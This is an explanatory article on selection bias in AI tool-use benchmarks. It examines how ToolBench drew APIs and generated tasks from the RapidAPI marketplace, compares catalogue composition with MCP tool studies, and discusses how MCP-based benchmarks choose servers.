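# Selection bias in tool-use benchmarks built from public API marketplaces

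## How is a test of AI agents made from a public API catalogue?

A tool-use benchmark is a standard set of tasks that measures how well an AI system uses other software, for example to look up a flight, convert a currency or send a message. Since 2023, many such benchmarks have taken their tools from public API marketplaces, websites where independent developers list small online services for other programmers to use. RapidAPI is the best known. These marketplaces give researchers thousands of working tools at little cost, but the results then depend on which tools developers chose to publish and researchers managed to call. Those tools may differ a good deal from the ones that a company or a private user cares about. Statisticians call the resulting distortion selection bias.

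ToolBench, a dataset and benchmark from 2023, is the usual example, because later projects have reused its tools and its way of writing tasks.

### One call, step by step

An API (application programming interface) lets one program request data or an action from another. Programs use a REST API over the web through a few standard requests, mainly GET to read data and POST to send or create it. For example, a program that knows a weather service's address and parameters can send a GET request for Houston and receive a short structured reply with the temperature.

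A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry its requests to the outside world. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, define a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model writes the function call and its arguments. In their example, a user asks about today's weather. The model begins its answer with "It is" and then writes the call check_weather() in place of the next word. Once the call is complete, the system stops generating text and the weather server runs the call, returning "sunny". This result replaces the call in the answer, and the model finishes the sentence.

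An agent is a language model that works through a whole task by choosing a tool, calling it, reading the result and deciding what to do next. For each tool, it normally receives only the name, text description and list of parameters that the publisher supplied.

Those descriptions can contain errors. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced ToolBench, includes the RapidAPI listing for EntreAPI Faker, a service that generates made-up data for developers testing their applications. One function, misspelled "Longitute", answers a GET request with a random longitude. It has no required parameters and three optional ones, but the descriptions of all three refer to latitude. Other functions in the listing return a random true-or-false value, a random gender or a sentence of filler text.

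### What the crawl kept

RapidAPI was a practical source for ToolBench because a developer who registers for one key can test and connect to the services on the site. The marketplace sorts its listings into 49 broad categories, such as sports, finance and weather, and more than 500 narrower collections, such as database APIs. In ToolBench's counts, a "tool" is one provider's bundle of one or more APIs. ToolBench's builders copied each API's description, request method, parameters, code snippet and example response.

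Their first crawl gathered 10,853 tools with 53,190 APIs. They tested whether each API worked at all and discarded the ones that did not. They then called the remainder to get an example response, dropping APIs that were consistently slow and APIs that sent back poor material such as raw web-page code or an error message. That left 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs, about 31% of the APIs in the crawl. (The filter could have been harsher: Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, repeated their checks every week and kept 7.1%.)

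The filter is reasonable engineering, since no agent can complete a task that depends on a dead API, but the APIs that survive it are probably not a random sample. An API passes if a stranger with a marketplace key sends one test call and quickly gets a clean reply. A service that works only for existing customers, or that takes hours to process a request, would tend to fail that test even if it is reliable for its intended users. It is hard to tell how much this matters because the paper does not break down the 36,726 discarded APIs by category or reason.

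The builders also shortened any response from the surviving APIs that ran past 1,024 tokens (the word pieces in which language models read text). They first removed fields that ChatGPT had marked as unimportant, and if the response was still too long, they kept only the first 1,024 tokens. They had little choice, because the models of 2023 could not read long inputs. But this spared the agent the work of finding one relevant line in a long, messy reply.

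### Requests invented to fit the tools

Qin and colleagues started with tools rather than with tasks that people wanted done. They drew a few APIs from the catalogue, gave the documentation to ChatGPT and asked it to invent requests that would need those APIs.

Each prompt contained the documentation of the sampled APIs and three examples, chosen at random from a set written by human experts (12 for single tools, 36 for several tools). ChatGPT had to return ten requests, each with a list of the APIs it needed. Each request had to require more than one API call, be at least thirty words long, include every required parameter and avoid naming the API to use. ChatGPT was to make up street names, products and companies as needed to fill in the parameters. The last three requests were to be long and complicated. The builders then discarded any request that listed an API outside the sample.

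The prompt for writing requests that use several tools includes an example with three: a source of NBA news, a source of cat facts and a hotel service. Two of the hotel service's three functions have "Deprecated" in their names. In the example, someone wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and throw a party for it, and asks for cat facts and NBA news for inspiration and a hotel near downtown Houston. This is quite an ingenious way to combine the three tools, but it is a poor guide to what people ask of an assistant, and nothing in the procedure required it to be realistic.

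The mix of tasks therefore reflects the catalogue rather than what users ask for. This is clearest for requests that involve one tool, because the builders went through the tools one by one and generated requests for each, regardless of demand. A generator of random test data gets requests just as a widely used travel service does, and if the marketplace has forty listings for sports scores and one for tax forms, sports scores will get roughly forty times as many tasks.

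Combining tools was harder. Most tools on RapidAPI have nothing to do with one another, so a random handful seldom fits into one natural request. The builders therefore used the marketplace's own groupings: they picked two to five tools from the same category or the same collection, and at most three APIs from each. This produced three groups of tasks, which papers still refer to by their labels:

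| Group | Where the tools come from | Requests generated |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | one tool | 87,413 |
| I2 | several tools in one category | 84,815 |
| I3 | several tools in one collection | 25,251 |

The sampling plan determines the proportion of each kind of request. More than half of the requests need several tools, but nobody had measured how often real users' requests do. A job that crosses categories, such as finding an invoice in an email, checking it against an order and paying it, can appear only if some collection on the site happens to include all the tools it needs.

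Qin and colleagues report that human evaluators found the requests highly diverse and that the requests cover a range of practical scenarios. But a diverse set can cover a whole catalogue in proportions far from those of real use. Drawing tools from one category also seems not to have solved the problem of odd combinations. In *Quality Matters*, Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ran automatic checks on about 125,000 of ToolBench's training tasks. They found that 22.1% of the requests were incoherent, 18.2% asked for something the supplied APIs could not do and 20.4% left out a necessary detail. Altogether, 47.3% had at least one of these faults. The exact figures may be unreliable, since the checker was itself ChatGPT and agreed with human annotators on this combined measure in only 72% of 50 test cases.

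A comparison with a second dataset, ToolAlpaca, is more informative. Its tasks need at most two related tools, and the same checks found 4.1% of its requests incoherent. This suggests that forcing tools together caused much of the incoherence in ToolBench, although the two datasets also differ in how clear their documentation is. Iskander and colleagues quote a ToolBench request in which the user begins by asking for classic films for a family movie night and ends by asking for the latest versions of three programming languages for a cousin. Human-written examples can have this problem too. In one, the user asks about local hotels, but none of the four tools provided relates to hotels.

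These faults matter for the test as well as for training. A language model also wrote the 1,100 tasks in ToolBench's test set, and ToolBench's makers did not check them by hand. Iskander and colleagues inspected 674 of these tasks, repaired the faulty ones they could, and discarded those they couldn't, which left 420.

A careful reader can spot incoherent requests, but it is harder to see what the requests leave out. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of tools, note that tools selected by a rule of thumb may not be used together in practice, and that invented requests may miss a tool's natural uses. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the behaviour of real users, who spread what they want over several messages and mix new tasks with clarifications and small talk. ToolBench's prompt ruled most of that out by requiring every parameter up front.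 Yu and colleagues conclude that the apparent progress on older benchmarks is spurious, which seems too strong to me. An agent can have become much better at fully specified requests and still be poor at vague ones. In that case, the progress is real, and the mistake is to assume it extends to vague requests.

### Why builders still work backwards

There are good reasons to build tasks from the tools rather than from user requests. *Firefly* (2026), a method for generating tool-call data from real APIs, builds its tasks from calls that have already run, to guarantee that each task is achievable and that the recorded answer is right. A real user's request may need a tool that is missing from the set, and somebody has to work out the correct answer by hand, which is slow for a hundred tasks and impractical for a hundred thousand.

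This method is still in use. In *ToolSpace* (2026), for example, a language model writes each task from an executable chain of tool calls and the changes the chain causes, without naming the tools or giving their order. The task stays in the dataset only if rerunning the chain passes every check. ToolSpace therefore checks much more carefully than ToolBench did whether a task can be solved, but it does no more than ToolBench did to establish whether anyone would ask for it.

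In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this approach a dominant paradigm for producing tool-use data at scale. They also object that builders usually start from chains of calls that succeeded, so the data contain few cases in which a rule blocks the action, such as a payment from an account without enough money, and the agent has to explain, negotiate or find another way. Zeng and colleagues have an interest in this criticism because they are promoting a rival method that deliberately starts from situations close to such limits. Their logic is still sound, because someone who writes a request by looking at a transfer that went through will rarely write one where the right response was to refuse the transfer.

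*Firefly* uses a language model to score each task from 0 to 10 for realism and reject those below 5. Together with four other criteria, this filter removes about half of the candidates. A realism filter should catch the cat party task, but it cannot add requests that nobody generated, which are the larger concern.

ToolBench itself is still in use. In *ToolOmni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on ToolBench tasks and tested it against the benchmark's collection of more than 16,000 APIs. During training, a language model imitated the tools' responses. Their results therefore still depended on choices that a few researchers made about one marketplace in 2023.

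### Searching for solutions and keeping the successes

ToolBench was meant for training as well as testing, and training required worked solutions. The builders asked ChatGPT to find a sequence of real API calls that led to an answer for each request.

The standard method at the time, ReACT, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting in a single sequence. Qin and colleagues found that one wrong call often ruined the whole attempt, because the model would keep repeating the mistake or invent APIs that did not exist. They replaced the single sequence with a tree search. At each step, the model writes out its reasoning, names an API, fills in the parameters and receives the real response. It can then continue along that branch or abandon it, in which case the search returns to an earlier step and starts a new branch. The prompt lists the actions already tried at that step and asks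 for a different one. In the Houston example, an agent that gets an error from one hotel function could go back and try another.

This is a depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it will go before trying the next. A breadth-first search would explore all the options at one level before moving deeper. Since one valid solution was enough, going deep first saved a great deal of money on calls to the model. The builders also simplified the search by not ranking the branches, because they had noticed that the first one the model proposed was usually the best. When the model never needs to turn back, the search costs no more than ReACT.

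In a trial with ChatGPT, the tree search had an average pass rate (the share of tasks that a judge counts as successfully handled) of 63.8%, compared with 35.3% for ReACT and 44.5% for ReACT repeated until it had cost as much as the tree search. The difference was greatest on tasks that combined tools from a collection, where the rates were 62.8% for the tree search, 27.6% for ReACT and 34.6% for repeated ReACT.

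The builders then ran the search on all the generated requests and kept only the 126,486 for which it found a passing solution, about 64% of the total. They dropped the rest because a model that learns by imitation should not learn from failures. This removed the tasks that the 2023 version of ChatGPT could not complete even with backtracking, so the dropped requests were not a random sample. ChatGPT may have failed because a task was difficult, because it made no sense or because an API malfunctioned that day. A later, stronger model might have learned most from the difficult tasks.

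This last filter applies only to the training data. The test tasks are requests with no stored solutions. The test and the training data share the catalogue, the filter on APIs and the practice of writing requests to fit the tools.

### The frame and the target

In survey statistics, the target population is the whole set of things about which someone wants to draw a conclusion. For a bank considering an agent for customer service, it would be the requests its customers make and the systems the agent would have to operate. The sampling frame is the list from which the sample is drawn, here RapidAPI's listings after the crawl and the filter. Selection bias is a systematic difference between the benchmark's result and the result in the target population, caused by the way tools and tasks were chosen. Because the difference is systematic, adding more tasks chosen the same way makes the result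 more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

A University of Michigan survey glossary lists, under *Coverage error*, the ways a frame can fail to match its target, and most of them apply here. Some members of the target are missing from the frame, as the bank's internal systems are missing from RapidAPI. Some entries in the frame lie outside the target, as the random longitude generator would for the bank. Several entries may also stand for the same thing. There are signs of this in ToolBench, where Qin and colleagues noticed that many of the APIs they had assigned to a task could be replaced by similar ones from elsewhere in the catalogue that worked better.

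Building a benchmark is a form of sampling, though most builders do not think of it that way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, points out that the items in any benchmark are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items. It found that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. ToolBench used random draws within categories and collections, which is better than choosing by preference but cannot correct for anything missing from the list it drew from.

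Whether any of this harms a conclusion depends on whether a result found with the benchmark's tools also holds for other tools. Qin and colleagues tested their model, ToolLLaMA, on new requests for tools it had seen in training, new tools in categories it had seen, and tools in categories it had never seen. It did well on all three. But even the tools in unseen categories came from the same marketplace, had passed the same filter, and came with requests generated by the same kind of prompt, so the result shows transfer only among tools selected in the same way.

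ToolLLaMA's developers also ran one test outside their own catalogue, on APIBench, a dataset about calling machine-learning models from three public hubs. Given the right documentation, ToolLLaMA wrote a correct call in 88.8% of cases on the Hugging Face portion, against 89.3% for a model trained on APIBench itself. This is evidence that the ability to write well-formed calls from documentation carries over to another public catalogue. However, they checked only the form of the calls and did not run them.

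### The score as a weighted sum

A benchmark's headline number is an average over tasks of different kinds. Let each kind k have a weight wₖ, its share of the benchmark, and let sₖ be the agent's success rate on it. The weights add up to 1, and the score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The number that a user of the benchmark would like to know has the same form, with the target population's weights vₖ and the success rates tₖ that the agent would have on the target's own tasks:

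T = v₁t₁ + v₂t₂ + … + vₙtₙ

Selection bias is the difference S − T, and there are three ways for it to arise.

The weights may be wrong. ToolBench's published results make a neat illustration. The authors divided the test into six parts, three with single-tool tasks (I1), two with tools from one category (I2) and one with tools from one collection (I3), and the overall figure is the plain average of the six. That gives the three groups weights of one half, one third and one sixth. Here are the pass rates, averaged within each group, for ChatGPT and for ToolLLaMA, both using the tree search:

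| Group | Weight | ChatGPT | ToolLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 1/2 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| I2 | 1/3 | 73.3% | 77.0% |
| I3 | 1/6 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Overall | 1 | 64.8% | 66.7% |

ToolLLaMA is 1.9 points ahead overall, and all of that lead comes from the tasks with several tools. The two systems are level for users who only ever need one tool at a time, but the gap is nearly twice as wide for users who constantly combine tools from one category. The pass rates are the same in each case, and only the weights differ. The published weights reflect how many test parts there are of each kind.

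The benchmark may also lack whole kinds of task that occur in the target, which gives them a weight of zero. Suppose that the benchmark perfectly represents the kinds it does cover and that the agent succeeds on 80% of them. Suppose too that 30% of the target's tasks are of kinds the benchmark lacks, and that the agent would succeed on 40% of those. Its true success rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%, so the benchmark score is 12 percentage points too high. In general, the error equals the missing share multiplied by the difference in success rate between covered and missing kinds. If the success rates are the same, there is no bias however much is missing, so an absent category alone does not show that the score is biased. Measuring the difference requires testing the agent on the missing kinds, because the benchmark has no data on them.

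Finally, even when the weights are right and every kind is present, the cases within a kind can be easier than those in the target, which makes sₖ higher than tₖ. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics exams that forbid calculators. These exams use numbers that are convenient for hand arithmetic, so a model's results on them are weak evidence of how it handles larger numbers. ToolBench's hotel searches may similarly be much easier than actual hotel bookings, though both are the same kind of task. The APIs behind the searches answered promptly in testing, the long replies have been shortened, and the user has already supplied every detail.

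The bias can also lower an agent's score. Requests that make no sense, or that combine three unrelated tools for no reason, may well be harder than anything a normal user would ask. Without measuring the bias, one cannot be sure whether it raises or lowers scores overall.

The three cases also call for different remedies. Reweighting, or recomputing the score with the target's weights in place of the benchmark's, corrects the first. It can't correct the second, because there are no results to reweight, or the third, because it applies the right weight to the wrong success rate. It also requires knowing the target's weights. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) observes that people who test agents on synthetic data typically don't check it systematically against real data, and proposes, among other checks, comparing how often each tool appears in the synthetic and real data. That comparison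 requires a record of what real users did, and ToolBench, whose requests all came from ChatGPT, doesn't contain one.

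## Which kinds of tool does the catalogue over-represent and under-represent?

ToolBench's builders wrote single-tool requests one listing at a time, so the mix of services on RapidAPI largely determined the mix of those tasks. Kwak, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 13,000 APIs from RapidAPI for *TOOLHAYSTACK*, a later benchmark that tests whether agents can keep track of long conversations. Their counts of the APIs in the 30 largest of 42 categories give a fair idea of the mix of services. Some category labels overlap, so the table below merges the pairs that differ only in wording and shows a selection of the rest.

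| RapidAPI category | APIs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,522 | 11.5% |
| Business, Business Software | 1,138 | 8.6% |
| eCommerce, Commerce | 1,132 | 8.5% |
| Finance, Financial | 1,022 | 7.7% |
| Social | 926 | 7.0% |
| Other | 838 | 6.3% |
| Entertainment | 690 | 5.2% |
| Sports | 677 | 5.1% |
| Music | 514 | 3.9% |
| Gaming | 397 | 3.0% |
| Education | 361 | 2.7% |
| Email | 356 | 2.7% |
| Database | 299 | 2.3% |
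| Health and Fitness | 124 | 0.9% |

(The shares use a total of about 13,260, which the paper's own percentages imply. The paper prints 5.20% for sports, apparently repeated from the row above.)

Leisure categories (entertainment, sports, music, gaming, media and films) make up about 20% of the APIs, while health and fitness makes up less than 1%. The 30 listed labels include none for law, government, manufacturing or personnel management. Such services may be filed under "Business" or "Other", or in the twelve smaller categories that the paper does not list, which together hold only about 3% of the APIs.

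These figures are approximate for ToolBench because Kwak and colleagues made their own crawl two years later and removed APIs that lacked stable addresses or adequate documentation. The figures are also shares of the catalogue rather than of the test, which has 453 examples and uses a limited number of APIs.

The category labels also obscure how varied the tools are. *ToolWeaver* (2026), a method for helping models find the right tool in a large collection, illustrates ToolBench's variety with an API that extracts details from a Thai driving licence and another that turns a web address into a QR code. Neither is much like the weather lookup usually used to introduce tool use, and it isn't obvious which category either belongs in.

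There seems to be no published count of how many of ToolBench's APIs are read tools, which only return information, and how many are write tools, which change something outside the agent. ToolBench records whether each API takes a GET or a POST request, but this gives only a rough estimate, because some read tools use POST. For example, a program that reads a driving licence has to receive a picture of it, and a developer would normally use POST for that, even though the program only returns the text. Counting every POST as a write would therefore overstate the share of write tools.

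### What sells by the call

A marketplace suits services that strangers can use immediately and pay for one call at a time. Last night's basketball score is as useful to the thousandth caller as to the first, and costs almost nothing to send again. The payroll records of one hospital in Houston are valuable only to the hospital and its staff, so an API that returns them would have few buyers.

The seller doesn't have to own the underlying service either. Anyone with some programming skill can collect prices, posts or match results from public web pages and charge for access to them. This is probably one reason the social, e-commerce and sports categories are so large. A QR code generator is even easier to offer because it doesn't require collecting any data.

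The single RapidAPI key adds to this bias. It identifies the developer making the call, which is enough to fetch a sports score. To read someone's inbox, an agent also needs that person's permission, which normally means a separate login with the mail provider. A developer can list such a tool on the marketplace, but a researcher who tests it with only a marketplace key and no mailbox will probably get an error. ToolBench's filter dropped APIs that returned errors, so the 356 APIs in the email category may include very few that can read a real inbox.

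A web service also runs on its provider's computers, so it can't rename a file on the user's laptop or click a button in the user's open browser window. Today's agents commonly use tools that do these things, but those tools are programs that have to be installed, so a marketplace that sells remote calls is unlikely to list many of them.

Some systems would stay off the marketplace even if they fitted it technically. A company might earn a few cents per call by letting strangers approve refunds or change customer records, and lose far more from a single fraudulent request. Postman's *2025 State of the API Report* (2025), which surveyed more than 5,700 developers, architects and executives, found that 51% of developers were concerned about unauthorised or excessive calls from AI agents, 49% about AI systems reaching sensitive data, and 46% about AI systems leaking API credentials. This is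 only indirect evidence, since these concerns are about agents in general and the respondents did not say that they had kept an API off a marketplace because of them.

The same survey suggests that selling to strangers is not the main reason for having an API. Postman found that 65% of organisations earn revenue from their APIs, but only 22% cited new revenue streams such as developer programmes, partnerships and marketplaces. More cited a better user experience (54%) and less engineering work (42%), and an API can deliver both without appearing in a public list.

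### The APIs that nobody outside can see

Postman, which sells software for building and testing APIs, has also asked what share of APIs are private (for use inside one organisation), partner (open to selected outside firms) or public. Its *2024 State of API Report* (2024) reported that 56% were private, 26% partner and 18% public. The *2023 State of the API Report* (2023) reported 61% private and 14% public. The private share had been 58% in each of the two years before that.

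This is a vendor's survey. Postman asked people what percentage of their organisation's APIs fell into each group, and many of them may not have known. If it then averaged the answers, a start-up with five APIs would count for as much as a bank with five thousand. Postman also has a commercial interest in a high private share, because it sells tools for cataloguing and documenting internal APIs, and its 2023 report follows the figure with a remark that teams need such tools. But the reported private share is well above half in all four years, and the sample would have to be very lopsided to reverse that.

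If the 2024 split is roughly right, a public marketplace can draw on less than a fifth of the APIs that organisations have built. The real proportion is lower, because many providers of public APIs sign up customers on their own websites instead. This biases a benchmark score only if agents perform differently on the missing APIs. There is some reason to expect a difference, because the conditions that keep an API private, such as sensitive data, user-specific permissions and mistakes with serious consequences, also affect how an agent has to use it.

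Documentation may also differ between public and internal APIs. According to Postman, developers choosing a public API rank good documentation above performance and security, so a provider who wants outside customers has to write some. People who use their own company's APIs often have no alternative, and they named inconsistent documentation as the biggest obstacle to learning them.

### What agents have been given since 2024

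Developers on RapidAPI built their services for human programmers. Many tools are now written for agents, most of them as Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, and an MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to any agent that supports the standard. Two large-scale studies have counted these tools, and their results can be compared with RapidAPI's catalogue.

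Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, identified 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of the servers came from GitHub, and the rest from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Stein used a language model to match each tool to the kind of work it supports, based on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks. Software and IT work accounted for 67% of the tools. Business management, finance and customer service came next with 18%, followed by science with 5%.

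Stein estimated use from monthly download counts on NPM and PyPI, two public libraries from which programmers install packages. The counts were available for 3,854 of the servers. Servers mainly for software and IT work received 90% of the downloads.

The model also sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools are close to write tools, but they also include tools for running code and controlling a browser, which an agent can use just to look something up. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because people adopted tools for operating a browser or a whole computer.

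The rise is probably real, but the percentages need some care because the early ones are based on few downloads. The monthly total grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Downloads also don't measure how often agents call each tool. An agent that reads ten files before it edits one makes mostly read calls, whichever tools its owner has installed. Stein counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a browser server with twenty tools adds twenty uses even if the agent calls only two.

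The download figures are also biased towards tools that programmers install on their own machines, because they leave out remote servers and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots. Stein checked this against usage counts from Smithery, which include remote servers. IT tools still made up 80% of uses there, compared with 90% in the download figures, but the share for all other tools was twice as large, at 20%.

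### Why one count gives 67% and another 15%

A much larger study appears to contradict the finding that software dominates. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected servers from 17 marketplaces and extracted 1,328,233 tools from their source code. They placed 953,172 of these in a detailed map of functions called MCPacific. Software development is the largest of its 18 domains but has only 15.0% of the tools. Infrastructure has 11.3% and business 11.0%.

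The disagreement between 67% and 15% probably comes mostly from the categories. Downloads do not explain it, because both figures are shares of published tools. Stein classifies tools by the kind of work they support, and one very broad heading covers the design, running and maintenance of all IT systems. Tang and colleagues classify tools by the operation they perform. Their 18 domains, merged from categories that marketplaces already used, separate software development from infrastructure, artificial intelligence, data, security, web and general tooling.

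Stein's method would probably count a database query tool as IT work, because a database administrator would use it, while Tang and colleagues might well file it under data. Across hundreds of thousands of tools, differences like this can change the software share substantially. Software development and infrastructure alone make up 26.3%, and adding the other technical domains would bring the total closer to Stein's figure, though perhaps not all the way.

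Tang and colleagues conclude that MCP has outgrown software development, since 85% of tools serve other domains. This is easy to misread, because many of those tools are still for people who build or run computer systems. A benchmark builder who took the 85% to mean mostly shopping, travel and medicine would choose quite the wrong set of tools.

The sources differ too. Stein required a GitHub project to have at least one star, the site's equivalent of a like, and to describe its tools clearly in its introduction. Tang and colleagues read the code itself and included projects with no stars, so their collection has more obscure servers. It also draws heavily on Chinese marketplaces, one of which supplied more than a third of the valid listings before duplicates were removed. But it covers only seven programming languages and leaves out closed-source and remote-only servers, and neither study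 could include private tools.

Both studies used language models to sort the tools. In Stein's check, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning agreed with the model's choice of work domain 78% of the time, but their agreement with one another was only fair after correcting for chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They agreed more on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts, with a kappa of 0.7. Tang and colleagues used a second model to check a random sample of 200 tools, and it rated 87% as correctly placed at the finest level of the map. Errors of this size matter for small categories but are unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 15% and 67%.

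### Tools, calls or consequences

Even with perfect categories, there would be no single set of correct proportions. Stein's data show how much depends on whether one counts the tools that people publish or the ones they install:

| Kind of MCP tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (reading data) | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning (analysing data) | 13.4% | 3.3% |
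| Action (changing something) | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose, such as browser control | 14.3% | 45.4% |
| Published by registered companies | 4.8% | 58% |

(The first three rows divide up all the tools, and the last two cut across them.)

A benchmark could fairly be described as representative of MCP whether it sampled published tools at random or weighted them by downloads, but the two methods would select different tools. Random sampling would produce a benchmark that mostly tests reading, with fewer than one tool in twenty from a registered company. Weighting by downloads would produce one that mostly tests actions and relies heavily on a few popular servers from established firms.

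Counts of published tools also include duplicates. Tang and colleagues found 18 separate tools that send an email through Gmail, in projects with between 0 and 1,015 stars. Nearly three quarters of the tools in their map have at least 20 others that do roughly the same thing, while almost a quarter of the 58,915 distinct functions have just one tool. If each function is counted once, software development's share falls only slightly, from 15.0% to 13.9%, but mathematics falls from about 0.6% to under 0.3% because its developers repeatedly write the same few calculators. If RapidAPI has a similar amount of duplication, which seems likely for things like exchange rates and sports scores, some of its large categories are large mainly because many developers published tools that do the same thing.

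Neither study counts calls, the closest measure of what agents do. Stein compares the downloads with other researchers' figures for the use of AI products. Computing and mathematical occupations employ about 1.8% of the world's workers, but they account for 6.5% of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, about 37% of ChatGPT use, 52% of use through Anthropic's API and 92% of MCP downloads. These studies did not all classify tasks in the same way or cover the same months, so small differences between them mean little. But the range from 2% to 92% is far too wide to be explained by method alone. The products also have different users, and developers are especially keen on agents.

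Weighting tools by the stakes of the work they support changes the proportions again. In an O\*NET survey, workers rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or money. Stein used these ratings to grade the occupations that action tools support, and found that most of the tools support medium-stakes jobs, such as systems administration. High-stakes occupations other than finance had relatively few tools. The number of public servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

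However, an occupation's rating is a crude guide to how risky its tools are. Stein notes that tools for high-stakes jobs usually handle the less risky parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Private systems may also contain riskier tools than any public list does.

Someone measuring how well agents search a large catalogue should probably count tools, because duplicates and obscure entries are part of the difficulty. A company estimating how often its assistant will fail customers needs to count calls. A regulator worried about rare but serious errors may care more about a write tool that an agent uses once a month than a lookup it uses a thousand times a day. RapidAPI's listings don't closely match any of these weightings. They reflect what developers thought they could sell, which is closest to a count of published tools.

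### One ratio, worked through

The simplest measure of over-representation is a category's share of the catalogue divided by its share of a reference list. A ratio above 1 means the catalogue over-represents the category relative to that list, and a ratio below 1 means it under-represents the category.

Take business tools, with MCPacific as the reference. RapidAPI's two business categories hold 1,138 of about 13,260 APIs, or 8.6%. The business domain in the map by Tang and colleagues has 11.0% of the tools. The ratio is

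8.6% ÷ 11.0% ≈ 0.78

so RapidAPI seems to have about a fifth too few business tools.

The labels do not support that conclusion. None of MCPacific's 18 domains is called commerce, so tools for online shops must be listed under other domains, and many of them are probably under business. If all of RapidAPI's commerce APIs are counted as business, its business share doubles to 17.1% and the ratio becomes 1.56, so the catalogue appears to over-represent business tools by more than half. The true ratio is presumably between this one and the earlier one, and finding it would require sorting both collections with the same classifier.

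Stein's categories match slightly better, because the heading for business, finance and customer service explicitly includes trading and e-commerce. The corresponding RapidAPI categories (business, finance and commerce) add up to 24.8%, which is about 1.4 times the heading's 18% share of published MCP tools and about 5 times its 5% share of server downloads. RapidAPI appears to over-represent these tools on both measures, but the degree depends almost entirely on whether one counts published tools or downloads.

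The comparison for software is more robust. None of RapidAPI's 30 largest categories is called software development. A generous count, which treats everything under data, database, tools, business software, search and text analysis as software and IT work, gives about 21%. Adding "Other" and all the unlisted categories raises this to roughly 30%, still less than half of Stein's 67%. Stein's heading includes search tools, so some of RapidAPI's social media and shopping lookups might also count under the same method. But closing the gap would require counting more than half of the remaining catalogue, which includes football scores and recipes. Software tools therefore very likely make up a smaller share of RapidAPI's catalogue than of the tools that developers now publish for agents.

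All of these ratios compare one public list with another, so they cannot measure how under-represented private tools are. A bank's internal payments system, for example, is missing from both the catalogue and the reference, which makes its ratio zero divided by zero. Even a random sample from an MCP registry would leave out private tools, because it would reproduce the registry's proportions.

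## Do benchmarks built on Model Context Protocol servers avoid the bias?

Benchmarks built on MCP servers avoid the bias only partly. Their tools fit together better than those from RapidAPI, and benchmark builders can run them on their own computers. But builders still tend to pick servers that an outsider can easily start and call, and their selections are far smaller than ToolBench's.

Tools from MCP servers fit together better because a server usually offers several that one developer wrote for related jobs. The National Parks server can find a park, check its alerts and list its campgrounds. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) combines it with maps and weather data in a task about a week of hiking and camping from Denver. The agent has to find the closest parks with campgrounds, flag the days when rain is likely and work out each drive. This request is much more natural than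 the one in ToolBench about a party for a newborn cat.

Researchers can download many MCP servers as packages and keep them at one version, whereas a provider can change or remove a RapidAPI service at any time. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 55.6% of ToolBench's APIs are no longer available. Even at a fixed version, an MCP server may still depend on a live service, as a weather server does for its forecasts.

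The tasks still depend on the available tools. For MCP-Bench, a language model looked for chains in which one tool's output could serve as another's input, turned each chain into a request, and rewrote the request more vaguely so that it no longer named the tools. Mo and colleagues asked computer science students to propose tasks from their own experience, which should be closer to real demand. However, the students then had to complete each task with the tools in the collection, which ruled out any request that needed a missing tool. In total, 95 of the 300 proposed tasks were kept.

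### A few dozen servers

Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, had human experts write many more tasks, at an average of 4.6 hours of work each, but they too used a small set of servers:

| Benchmark | Servers | Tools | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 36 | 220 | 1,000 |
| MCP-Bench | 28 | 250 | 104 |
| LiveMCPBench | 70 | 527 | 95 |

(The tool counts drift a little: *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026) gives 257 for MCP-Bench's 28 servers.)

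ToolBench's closest equivalent to an MCP server is a provider's bundle of APIs. ToolBench has 3,451 bundles, roughly 50 to 120 times the number of servers in these MCP benchmarks.

A small set of servers can be unbiased if it is drawn at random. None of these builders sampled that way, and several preferred servers that work without an account.

Mo and colleagues began with 5,588 server listings from one marketplace. They removed every server that needed a key, then removed poor ones by hand, which left 70. For *MCP-AgentBench* (2025), three people spent a week reducing 369 candidates to 33, favouring servers that were easy to run, stable, text-based and stateless. A stateless server remembers nothing between calls, which suits lookups and calculations better than editing a document over several steps. *MCPVerse* (2025) keeps a few valuable servers that need keys but leaves Gmail and Notion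 out of its tasks because success with them is hard to check automatically. Both could still appear among the tools an agent has to ignore.

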